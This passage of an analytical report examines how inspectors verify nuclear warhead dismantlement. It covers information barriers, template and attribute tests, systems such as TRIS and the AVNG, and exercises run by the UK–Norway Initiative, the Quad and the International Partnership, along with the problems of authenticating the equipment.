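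The usual remedy is to give the equipment two modes. In open mode, it measures a known, unclassified item with a screen attached, and the inspector sees all the data. In secure mode, the inspector sees only the lights. MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, justifies the open mode because a security shell that is always closed is difficult to authenticate. But the measurements that count under a treaty are made in secure mode, so the open mode helps the inspector only if the equipment works the same way in both.

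Langner and colleagues report that two early American prototypes had intermittent faults, although nobody had rigged them. The faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where the builders had the information to diagnose them, and finding the causes took a long time. If the builders had trouble explaining the equipment's behaviour, an inspector who sees only the lights would have little chance of telling a fault from a deception. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host alone read error codes, through a data barrier that would stop the host from tampering. This would speed up repairs but also give the host more information about each failure than the inspector has.

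The paper also describes a simulator that imitates a detector by sending artificial pulses into the electronics. An inspector using it would no longer depend on the host's reference materials, but the test would not check the detector itself.

### Attributes and templates

The two sides must also agree on what to compare the hidden data with. An attribute test checks whether an item meets a published threshold, such as a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms. A template test compares the item's measurement with a stored measurement of a reference item, as INF inspectors did with their neutron benchmark.

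Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) explain in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* that attributes are weaker evidence than templates. Both sides know the attribute thresholds, which have to be loose enough to fit every weapon design the host might present, so other plutonium may also pass. Some of the most distinctive properties, such as the size of a weapon component, can't be used as attributes because a range narrow enough to be helpful would itself be secret. With a template, the inspector never learns the values, so the comparison can be much stricter. For example, a detector moved along the container could check that the parts inside have the same widths and positions as those in the reference item.

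The difficulty with templates is getting a first one that can be trusted, because if the reference item is a fake, every later copy of the fake will match it. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call a trustworthy reference item the "golden warhead" and suggest choosing it at random from warheads on missiles or elsewhere in the arsenal. Kane and colleagues favour deployed weapons because at least some of them presumably work. The parties must then store the template between inspections so that the inspector can't read it and the host can't change it. An attribute system stores no secrets and the inspector can test it with unclassified material, but it can't identify a particular type of warhead.

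The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia, is a template system designed to satisfy both sides. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a welded steel canister that holds two computers with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. Once secret data are present, the computers exchange only numbered codes, each standing for a fixed command or message.

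The red computer groups the gamma rays into 17 energy bands and subtracts the background. For each band, it squares the difference between the item and the template and divides by the variance expected from counting statistics and ordinary variation between items. The reduced chi-square is roughly the average of these figures, and the item passes if this value is below 4. An item can therefore pass with a typical difference of just under two standard deviations.

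TRIS has three main protections for the inspector:

- **The template.** The red computer signs it with a key made from two random numbers, one from each party. Neither party can work out the key alone, and it disappears when the power goes off, so neither can forge a template later.
- **The software.** The inspector enters a number, which the computer combines with all its programs to produce a digest. This must match the digest from an identical unit with trusted software. The host can't prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know the number.
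- **The canister.** A ten-minute scan looks for holes and checks the random crystal patterns in the welds, which are different in every canister.

A rigged computer could still defeat the software check by calculating the digest from a clean copy of the programs and using a different set for the measurement. A more obvious weakness of the first TRIS was that the commercial analyser that recorded the spectrum was outside the canister. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* lists this weakness, along with an internal chip whose data the software check did not cover. The third version puts the two computers in separate enclosures and positions the circuit boards so that X-rays can show them more clearly, according to *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024).

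Sandia used the same kind of canister in a portable attribute system, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS). TRADS had only a germanium gamma-ray detector. Thick plutonium absorbs many of its own gamma rays, so TRADS could calculate only the minimum mass that would account for the spectrum. Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, report an estimate of about 330 grams for a thin plate containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, but only 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams.

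An underestimate can't cause a false green by itself, but it forces the parties to set a low threshold. If the threshold were low enough for the ball to pass, the plate would pass too. A host could then present the plate in place of the ball and keep more than 80% of the plutonium.

Despite these weaknesses, most American and Russian work in the 1990s moved from templates to attributes. Yan and Glaser trace the change to unresolved worries about the sensitivity of templates and to the need to check plutonium bound for a new Russian storage facility at Mayak.

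### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to work out how the agency could monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Under existing voluntary arrangements, a state could withdraw such material at any time. The new monitoring would be permanent and would cover material still in classified forms, such as intact warhead components. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001) warned that decades could pass before inspections began if the states first had to convert everything to unclassified forms.

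Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants decided to accept classified forms of material without trying to prove that an item was a warhead or came from one. Attributes were a reasonable choice for this modest goal, because locking up a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium serves it as well as locking up a warhead component. The working group also treated a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as potentially significant and used that figure to decide how many items to check. Mayak was to hold up to 34 tons of plutonium, so 1% would have been about a third of a ton.

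The group first looked for a measurement that could not collect secret information, an idea that later zero-knowledge methods revived. It found nothing suitable and settled on checking three attributes behind an information barrier: whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapon-grade, and whether its mass is above a threshold set for each facility.

Deciding who would supply the equipment was harder. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), if the IAEA brought it, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods. If the host rejected the equipment, it might neither explain why nor return it. If the host accepted it, the IAEA would have to satisfy itself that nobody had tampered with it. Shea reported in 2001 that the equipment would have to be made in the country where it was used, and that the IAEA's normal authentication practices would not work. He called authentication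 the agency's most challenging task. The working group's answer was for the three parties to design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together.

By November 2001, the United States and Russia were close to a model verification agreement, then in its ninth draft. In September 2002 they declared the study complete, and neither concluded an agreement with the IAEA. Shea attributes this mainly to the new Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors. He also thinks that a separate US–Russian agreement on plutonium disposal, signed in 2000, had drawn political attention away from the Initiative. Mayhew adds that the parties had not settled authentication, costs or the meaning of "irreversible", but expects they could have done so with more time.

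In its final report, the working group said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent IAEA verification. This was optimistic about authentication, because the three parties had not yet built and tested the equipment intended for actual use. Yan and Glaser note that Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium in unclassified forms at Mayak, so it never used attribute measurements on weapon components there.

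### The Los Alamos demonstration

Meanwhile, American laboratories had tested a barrier on part of a real weapon. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium going to Mayak came from dismantled weapons, but Russia classified the mass and isotopic composition that would have shown this. The demonstration took place at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000, according to Avens, Doyle and Mullen (2001) in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*. A Livermore paper, *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, gives August 2001, but this must be an error, because Langner, Landry and colleagues (2001) had already described the event at a conference in July 2001. Their paper, *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States*, places it in the summer of 2000.

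The item was a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The system tested six attributes:

| Attribute | Test |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Its gamma-ray peaks stand out by at least five standard deviations |
| It is weapon-grade | The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 |
| There is enough of it | The mass is above 500 grams |
| It is old | The last purification was before 1 January 1997 |
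| It is not oxide | The neutron and gamma-ray signs of oxide do not both appear |
| It is symmetrical | None of eight groups of neutron detectors differs from the average by more than 15% |

The Americans acted as hosts and the Russians as inspectors. The hosts first used open mode to measure two unclassified samples, an asymmetrical stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then measured the pit in secure mode. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the two samples, the oxide, to be remeasured in secure mode. Finally, the hosts showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the system down, and the Russians examined the equipment up close and questioned the experts.

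The second measurement of the oxide was the visitors' best evidence that secure mode gave true results. The oxide should have failed at least the test for oxide, so the visitors would have noticed if the system showed green for everything in secure mode. But they could not see the pit's spectrum or independently confirm that the item was a pit. The hosts also knew when the item was in the detector. If an operator had secretly triggered a false answer for that one measurement, the lights for the oxide would still have been correct afterwards.

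The organisers did not claim to have ruled this out. One of their two stated aims was to persuade the Russians that full authentication "would be possible" for an inspecting party (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000, *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*).

### The AVNG

The three parties to the Trilateral Initiative specified the Attribute Verification System with Information Barrier, known as the AVNG after its neutron and gamma-ray measurements. The order to develop it dates from 30 November 2001, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, 2010). The United States paid for the system, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it in Sarov. After the Initiative ended, the two countries finished the work under a bilateral agreement on warhead safety and security.

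*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-day demonstration in June 2009, this time hosted by the Russians, at which VNIIEF showed the finished system to American and Russian observers. The system filled a shielded room and tested the Initiative's three attributes, with thresholds of 2 kilograms for the mass and 0.1 for the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.

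**Joint design.** The Americans had helped write the specifications and had reviewed the plans and test results over several years. The electronics used standard modules with well-defined functions. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the observers recognised all the components and were confident that the system could make the measurements. But they could not tell from the design whether the machine in Sarov matched it. Nobody removed randomly chosen modules for examination, although the modular design would have made this easier.

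**Video.** The observers followed the work with the AVNG from a conference room outside the secure area, by telephone in the mornings and by watching the recordings in the afternoons. To check that the videos were genuine, they phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's recording. These checks made it very hard to substitute an old video, but they could not show what was inside the equipment. The laboratory also reviewed the recordings before sending copies to the United States.

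**Reference sources.** Russia manufactured four plutonium oxide sources with certified masses and compositions. A Russian institute measured them and sealed them in containers. American experts analysed the institute's data and found that they agreed with the certificates, and staff checked the seals on camera at Sarov. The Americans therefore had good reason to think that these were the certified sources, although they still depended on Russian measurements. The correct lights for the three sources used in the demonstration were:

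| Source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red | Open mode, twice |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green | Open mode, once |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red | Open mode, twice; secure mode, once |

Kondratov and colleagues report that the AVNG showed the correct lights every time. It also handled an "imitator" correctly, a source that used californium to produce neutrons and europium to produce gamma rays at energies that did not match plutonium. Their account of the three days does not mention the fourth source, which would have been the most demanding test because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were right at both thresholds.

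At one point the American observers chose which source the operators would measure next. At another they asked for a calibration with an empty container, which should have failed and did. Because of these choices, the host could not have just programmed a series of correct answers in advance. However, Russian staff loaded each container and knew what was in it, so they could still have signalled to a rigged device after the observers had chosen.

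The AVNG could enter open mode only with a specially grooved container, which marked the contents as unclassified. This protected the host from accidentally displaying secret data, as long as nobody put a secret item in a grooved container. In open mode, the inspector could see the full spectrum and calculated values, which showed that the detectors and analysis worked.

The main safeguard against the AVNG behaving differently in secure mode was to split the work between two computers. The control computer received the signals about container type and mode. The measurement computer received neither, and the link between the two carried information only from the measurement computer to the control computer. If the AVNG matched its design, the measurement program had no mode signal to act on.

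That still leaves at least two ways to cheat. First, the link lets information flow in the other direction, to the control computer. If that computer helps to operate the lights, altered code in it could change the result after a correct measurement. Second, the measurement computer receives the spectrum of every item, so a program on it could recognise the four reference sources without any information about the mode. It could give correct results for those and show three green lights for anything else.

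On the third day, the operators tested secure mode using the 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25. They measured it in open mode, then filled in the container's groove so that it would count as classified, closed the doors, armed the alarms and measured it again. The lights were correct both times. This ruled out the crudest way to cheat, a system that always showed three green lights in secure mode. But it was a single run, on a source that was supposed to fail two of the three tests, and the operators knew which source it was. The demonstration never showed secure mode giving three green lights for a known source that should have passed all three tests. More runs would have helped, but runs on only the same four sources would not have caught a program that recognised them.

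The AVNG stored measurements only in temporary memory, which it wiped after each run or whenever something went wrong. On the last day, the operators opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as designed each time. These tests mainly addressed the host's worries about leaks and did little for the inspector, who could not go back to the erased data if a result looked suspicious.

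According to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), the AVNG also relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had. That gave inspectors more code to check. Thron and colleagues claim only that the features together increased the observers' confidence. Mayhew points out that the IAEA would have had to authenticate the system for itself before using it.

One of the later American systems to address the same problem, built between 2005 and 2008, used ordinary commercial parts that the team bought without revealing their purpose and then selected at random. China completed its own six-attribute system in 2011, similar in function to the one shown at Los Alamos. Karpius and Williams (2021), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, consider it well established that such equipment can measure plutonium and keep the data hidden. They think the main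 challenge now is to build a system that does this and can also be authenticated.

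## Designing the device together: the UK–Norway Initiative

The Americans who watched the AVNG demonstration had helped specify the machine, but they could not check that the one in Sarov matched the plans. The United Kingdom and Norway tried to cooperate more closely. Their scientists designed an information barrier together, and each country then built one from the shared design. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and this was the first time a nuclear-armed state had done this kind of research with a state that had none.

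In 2005, at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain had offered to work with such a state, and the work began in 2007. The British scientists came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. The Norwegians came from four institutions, including the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, was the independent observer. Three of its staff described the project in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010).

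The partners set out their starting assumptions in the UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009). They assumed that the two sides would trust only a device they had developed jointly, and that complex equipment would be hard to authenticate. Even if specialists managed it, they would have difficulty proving this to decision makers who lacked technical training. The device therefore had to be as simple as possible. Ministers who can't follow the engineers' evidence have to take their word for it when deciding whether to rely on a treaty.

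### Cobalt in place of plutonium

Britain and Norway would both have risked breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty if British scientists had discussed the plutonium in their warheads with Norwegians. The partners therefore began with cobalt-60 instead, a radioactive isotope used in industry and medicine. It emits gamma rays mainly at two well-separated energies, 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts, which a germanium detector can easily pick out.

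According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* (2010), this allowed the participants to "freely discuss" all the technical challenges. Because nothing about a cobalt source is secret, both teams could look at the same spectra, argue about the software and find out why a test had gone wrong. The builders of earlier American systems had struggled to diagnose faults when the barrier was closed, but in this project the people who would play the inspectors could see everything behind it.

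Cobalt was an imperfect stand-in because it made the problem easier. Plutonium emits gamma rays at many energies, some of them close together. A treaty would probably also require a test of the plutonium's isotopic composition as well as its presence, so the partners started with presence and left room in the design to measure isotopic ratios, possibly using cobalt-57 as a second stand-in.

But they could not be open about everything. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report to that year's review conference, the two governments say that nobody discussed or used proliferation-sensitive information at any point. The Norwegian designers therefore could not learn whether the barrier would work on a real British warhead, with its particular shape and surrounding materials. If their British colleagues knew of such a problem, they might not have been free to mention it.

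### How each side could check the barrier

The barrier consisted of a germanium detector and an electronic unit that compared the gamma rays with those of the declared material and lit a green or red light. The partners built the battery-powered unit in modules from standard commercial parts.

The modules let inspectors check equipment that the host had supplied. As the partners explain in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), their first report to a review conference, an inspector could ask the host to replace any module before a measurement and could then examine the one removed. After the measurement, every module except the data-processing module could be available for further checks.

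That exception matters because the data-processing module runs the software that determines which light comes on. The host has an obvious reason to keep the module, since it has handled the secret measurement. Inspectors could examine a module removed beforehand, but never the one that produced the result.

The initial project also left out the detector and its supporting electronics. Even a trustworthy processor will give a false answer if a rigged detector sends it false pulses, so designing the electronic unit jointly could not give the inspector confidence in the whole measurement.

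AWE built one prototype, and the two Norwegian institutions named above built the other. If two teams can separately build working units from the same plans, the plans are probably clear and complete. Having two units did not solve the trust problem, because both sides would still have to accept the one used on a warhead.

### From cobalt to plutonium

The first two prototypes were ready in 2009, and the partners completed a second jointly agreed system in 2010. They then adapted the barrier to measure plutonium. The new version shows a green light if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. The AVNG used the inverse ratio, so its upper limit of 0.1 for plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 would be a lower limit of 10 here.

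In autumn 2012, the partners tested the barrier on plutonium samples at a nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The samples had a range of isotopic ratios and masses on the order of hundreds of grams. The partners then modified the system to make its calculations more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate how often the barrier would give false positives and false negatives in a laboratory, but their 2015 report does not include the figures.

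Such figures would not directly show how far to trust a light during an inspection, because the chance of error depends on the item's true ratio, which the host may want to keep secret. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the measured ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5. An item with a true ratio of 8 would pass about once in 30,000 measurements, but one with a ratio of 9.5 would pass about one time in six. An honest host's item at 10.5 would fail about one time in six, which could start a dispute. Norway and the United Kingdom described interpreting results from an unknown item outside the laboratory as the remaining challenge.

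They also wrote software for the same mathematical analysis in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, but a program called a compiler must translate it into the binary code that the machine runs. An inspector who has approved the Ada text must still establish that the compiler added nothing. The other is in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the binary code. This leaves less room for something to be hidden in translation, but a person has to read many more small instructions to work out what the program does. The 2015 report does not say which version was easier to authenticate.

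Norwegian researchers continued to work on the method. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) applied it to spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium that a state without nuclear weapons is allowed to possess.

### Torland and Luvania

To try out the barrier and other inspection methods, the partners invented a treaty between Torland, a nuclear-armed state, and Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Luvania would monitor the dismantlement of one of them. The partners ran three exercises:

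| Exercise | Host (Torland) | Inspectors (Luvania) | Role of the barrier | Outcome for the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008: preparatory visit | Norway | United Kingdom | The parties negotiated its use | Agreement in principle on how to monitor |
| June 2009: dismantlement | Norway | United Kingdom | Used four times | High confidence |
| December 2010: preparatory visit under tight security | United Kingdom | Norway | Discussed as part of a future inspection | Low confidence |

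Norway played the nuclear-armed host first because this reduced the risk that British players would reveal anything about real weapons. It also let each side experience the other's problems. During the 2008 visit, the British inspectors asked to use the information barrier on the bomb outside its container, arguing that this would show they were measuring the bomb and not some other object. The Norwegian hosts suspected a ploy and refused. According to Cliff and colleagues, the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing. The request had a sound verification purpose, but the hosts could not agree to it without also giving the inspectors that opportunity to gather intelligence.

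In June 2009, the Norwegians dismantled the mock bomb, which contained a cobalt-60 source, in stages over several days. While inspectors watched, the host's staff used the barrier first on the container that was supposed to hold the complete bomb and then, after each stage of dismantlement, on the container that was supposed to hold the pit. Inspectors checked the other containers with ordinary radiation detectors to confirm that nothing radioactive was leaving in them.

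All four barrier measurements gave the expected result. The results showed that the equipment worked outside the laboratory, but they were a weak test of whether inspectors could trust it. Every container measured was supposed to hold cobalt, so a box that always showed green would have given the same four results. The host had also supplied all the equipment used in the dismantlement area, and the players only pretended to have authenticated and certified it. The exercise did not include any attempt to cheat.

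The inspectors did have a way to check the host's seals. In their own office, they added glitter in a clear adhesive to each seal, creating a random pattern that would be very hard for the host to copy. They photographed the seals in place and later compared the pictures on their own computer, switching rapidly between two images to make any difference stand out. This let them use seals supplied by the host without worrying that someone would swap them. A unique mark could similarly show that nobody had exchanged a barrier's case, but it would reveal nothing about the electronics inside.

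Neither side controlled the equipment perfectly. Some seals began to peel off painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. In a real inspection, the host would worry about this as much as the inspectors would worry about the seals.

In December 2010, the planners moved the exercise to a low-security building at an AWE site and disguised the building as a high-security one to see how stricter security would affect the exercise. They told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The hosts supplied and operated all the equipment. They allowed only four inspectors at a time into the storage building, for no more than 75 minutes, including time spent changing into protective clothing.

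The Norwegian inspectors obtained one concession, the right to choose two sets of seals at random from those the hosts offered. They could take one set away to destroy in testing and use the other. The hosts carried the set to be used in a clear plastic bag so the inspectors could keep it in view. Even so, Norway and the United Kingdom report that both sides lost sight of the seals at points on the way to the container. They thought random selection had given both parties some confidence in the equipment, but in their 2012 presentation they called the management of equipment and data movement "unsatisfactory".

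The inspectors also had to plan how to use an information barrier in the building. The host would not describe how the container was built or provide plans of the building, so the inspectors could not judge how easily the detector might be fooled. They left without a suitable measurement strategy. A jointly designed barrier would not have solved this problem, because they lacked information about the room and the container.

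### Trust and confidence

The inspectors felt much more confident in 2009 than in 2010, even though nobody had authenticated the barrier in 2009. That year they could follow the bomb through the whole process, and they called the host's cooperation exemplary. The exercises differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the host's behaviour, but their high confidence in 2009 can't have come from evidence that the barrier was genuine.

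The partners later worked with King's College London on student exercises to study trust and confidence. The researchers used "confidence" for a judgement based on evidence and "trust" for positive expectations about the other side's intentions. The 2015 report warns that familiarity may lead one party to mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process. Joint design carries the same risk. An inspector who has worked for years with likeable and competent colleagues has good reason to think well of them, but someone else may prepare the device for an inspection.

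*Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), from NORSAR, one of the Norwegian institutions, describes a December 2011 workshop where experts from twelve states without nuclear weapons discussed the exercises. They found the scenario realistic but noted that a real inspection might be more hostile. They also widely agreed that systems both sides could trust still needed major technical development.

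### The shared design and the finished device

Joint design helps the inspector. The inspector's engineers know what each module is for, so they can more easily notice an unexplained part, and they can object to a feature before anyone builds it. The two sides can study the software together using cobalt, when there is no secret to protect. They also end up with an agreed specification, which they need for authentication. It lets the inspector ask whether a particular device matches the design, instead of having to work out everything an unfamiliar device might do.

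A sound design doesn't guarantee that the device used in an inspection matches it. A host could alter one component the night before, and the drawings wouldn't show the change. Joint design makes it much harder to hide a function in the plans, but whoever has last private access to the device could still add one.

Cliff and colleagues therefore want the state without nuclear weapons to take part directly in manufacture and certification as well as design. This would protect the device for longer, but not after it left the workshop. The 2010 exercise suggests that keeping watch over it from then on would be hard, because two teams tried to keep a bag of seals in view during a single visit and failed. The remaining option is to compare finished devices with the design, for example by taking randomly chosen copies apart.

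### Problems the partners left open

In 2010, the partners wrote that the barrier was "not yet a deployable system". It could detect only the presence of a material, and they wanted to add tests for the grade of plutonium and its mass. They also noted that the system had already become more complex and would probably grow more so as they added functions. This conflicts with their starting assumption that only a simple device would be practical to authenticate. A barrier that detects cobalt is fairly easy to check, but its green light gives the inspector little information about a warhead. Each added test makes the light more informative but also means the inspector has more hardware or software to examine.

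The host's declaration also limits what inspectors can test. Torland had said that its Odin bombs contained plutonium but had not given the mass, so inspectors had no figure to check.

Even a full set of tests would not have shown that the first container held an Odin bomb. The partners called this the initialisation problem. The barrier can show that an object has properties consistent with a weapon, and seals can then show that the same object moved through dismantlement. But if the object was a fake from the start, the inspectors would be monitoring the dismantlement of a fake. Torland provided documents with serial numbers and dates, but the partners thought these had limited value unless measurements supported them.

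By 2015, the barrier could test the grade of plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners still described it as a research tool. They called the work of authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then protecting it "elaborate and time-consuming". They argued that the parties could not decide which threats authentication should address until they knew how the inspection would work. For example, a device that stays in the host's building for a year needs different protection from one that arrives on the morning of the inspection. They still believed that joint design could help if the specification covered the data, the analysis, all the hardware and software, and the device's whole working life.

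If joint design creates confidence, it does so mainly among the states that took part. A third state can read the specification, but it did not see the designers reject alternatives or test the prototypes. Reistad reported in *Disarmament Verification* (2016) that Britain and Norway were considering a small multilateral collaboration. The two countries later held an exercise with Sweden and the United States.

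## Inspections with many states: the Quad and the International Partnership

When several states inspect together, the host must assume that anything one inspector learns may reach every government on the team. Members without nuclear weapons are not allowed to receive any weapon design information. The inspectors also have a new problem, because their equipment may come from a fellow member that is allied with the host.

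Two groups have practised such inspections since 2015. Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, or the Quad. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification is much larger and has tested inspection procedures and detectors.

### LETTERPRESS

In October 2017, the Quad held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, calls it the first multilateral exercise of its kind to involve states with and without nuclear weapons.

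The UK–Norway exercises dealt with dismantling a single bomb. LETTERPRESS covered an earlier period, from removing warheads from deployment to delivering them for dismantlement. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the players also monitored warheads that stayed in service and compared them with those being withdrawn. This comparison could help with the initialisation problem, because a host that sent fakes for dismantlement would have to make them match its working weapons. The players also practised tracking warheads in storage and transport, and checking whether the host had declared everything on the site.

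The exercise used realistic casings and containers from the WE177, a British bomb retired in 1998, but the planners had to avoid anything that might reveal how to build a weapon. When Britain and the United States practised a dismantlement without other partners in 2011, they could use a high-fidelity mock-up of a nuclear device with real fissile material inside.

Neither the Quad's statement nor Plant's account specifies who supplied the verification equipment at Honington or who kept it between uses, so neither helps much with authentication. The published lessons are mostly about the inspection team. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, judged that the multilateral body succeeded within the exercise and that both kinds of state contributed. Plant noted in 2019 that the Quad had not published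 a detailed report like those Britain and Norway published on their exercises. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the host tried to cheat or how hard it tried.

### The International Partnership

The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched the International Partnership in December 2014. *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Switzerland and the United States, 2024) lists 30 countries and the European Union as members. Three of the members, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, have nuclear weapons. China and Russia observed the first phase but did not take part in the second, so the partnership's experience of what nuclear-armed hosts will accept comes from three allies.

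The first phase, which ended in November 2017, produced a 14-step model of how a state would dismantle a warhead, from taking it off its missile or aircraft to disposing of its parts. The second ran from March 2018 to December 2019 and included five practical exercises and demonstrations, according to IPNDV. In the third, the Partnership set up separate groups to study inspections from the inspector's side and the host's. Later in that phase, one working group studied how to verify that an invented nuclear-armed state, Ipindovia, had cut its arsenal from 500 warheads to none, and another studied how to verify that the arsenal stayed at 500.

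Trust in equipment remained an open problem. *Technical Challenges in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a set of slides by Chambers from the British Foreign Office, lists four key challenges, including how to trust equipment supplied by another party and how to trust data that come from untrusted equipment or pass through insecure networks. Plant reports that the partnership used the UK–Norway information barrier to stimulate technical discussion, but that the barrier did not become central to later research.

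### Testing detectors in Belgium

In September 2019, ten teams tested gamma-ray and neutron detectors at SCK CEN, the Belgian nuclear research centre in Mol. They measured mixed oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium oxides, behind various kinds of shielding. The centre knew the fuel's composition, so the teams could check their results against it. *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023) gives a plutonium content of up to 14% by weight, with plutonium-239 making up as much as 93% of the plutonium.

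This fuel shows why the choice of attributes matters. If nearly all of the remaining 7% of the plutonium was plutonium-240, the ratio of the two isotopes was about 7 ÷ 93 = 0.075, and the fuel would pass the AVNG's test for weapon-grade plutonium, which required a ratio below 0.1. The mass test would be harder to pass, because a host would need more than 14 kilograms of the fuel to reach 2 kilograms of plutonium.

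A second campaign in September 2023 came closer to the conditions of an inspection. According to *Results of the BeCamp2 measurement campaign*, ten teams measured items whose contents they did not know. The items contained various shielding materials and radioactive sources, including uranium-235 and plutonium.

Both campaigns tested whether the detectors work, which inspectors need to know before choosing equipment, but not whether one state would trust another's detector. Each team ran the instruments it had come to try out and had no reason to suspect that they had been rigged.

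### The container at Jülich

France and Germany organised the partnership's most detailed exercises, called NuDiVe ("nuclear disarmament verification"), at the Jülich research centre in Germany. The first, in September 2019, concentrated on procedures. The second, in April 2022, added more advanced equipment. Seven inspectors and seven hosts took part, according to Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022).

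The organisers' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes what happened. Ipindovia, which in this version had 1,000 warheads, had promised to cut them to 500. A team drawn from states with and without nuclear weapons had come to verify the dismantlement of one of them. The mock warhead contained californium and barium, which together imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. Several institutions supplied the main equipment:

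| Equipment | Supplied by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray camera | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | To find radioactive material hidden in the dismantlement room |
| TRIS | Sandia National Laboratories, United States | To confirm that the warhead matched its template, then record a new template of the nuclear material |
| Portal monitor | Federal Office for Radiation Protection, Germany | To detect plutonium leaving the area |
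| Electronic seal | Neumann Elektronik, a German company | To record any opening of the nuclear-material container |

Specialists from Sandia, the Japanese agency and the German office came to help with the equipment, but in the game they belonged to the host's team. The evaluators objected that some of them also watched the inspectors or carried inspection equipment. They thought these unclear roles made it very hard to keep track of instruments such as TRIS.

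The players mostly took authentication for granted. Tags on some equipment indicated that both sides had verified it. When the inspectors asked for an image file from the gamma-ray camera, the two teams simply declared the camera's computer authenticated. The exercise therefore could not show whether inspectors from many countries would agree that a machine from Sandia was genuine.

The procedure for transferring photographs and video was more rigorous. A member of the host's staff used an approved terminal to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, while inspectors watched. The inspectors reported the hash by voice to their office, where colleagues could check the received file against it. As with the IAEA's signed data, a match did not prove that the recording was true. The hosts then undermined this precaution by connecting a storage device that the inspectors had brought to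 the site to the terminal. Nobody had authenticated the device, so it could have carried malicious software.

The inspection failed because a container of nuclear material went unsealed into a room that nobody had checked for radioactive material or hiding places. On the fourth day, after the simulated dismantlement, the hosts should have sealed the container in the dismantlement room. They mistakenly thought that sealing it required the video terminal, so they proposed doing it in the equipment room. The inspectors present agreed without consulting their team leader.

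One camera then froze, leaving only one to cover the sealing. The electronic seal's terminal also had problems, and the hosts' technical staff brought in a back-up that nobody had declared authenticated. The hosts then recorded a TRIS template of the sealed container. This could not make up for the gap, because a new template can only describe what is in the container at the time of measurement.

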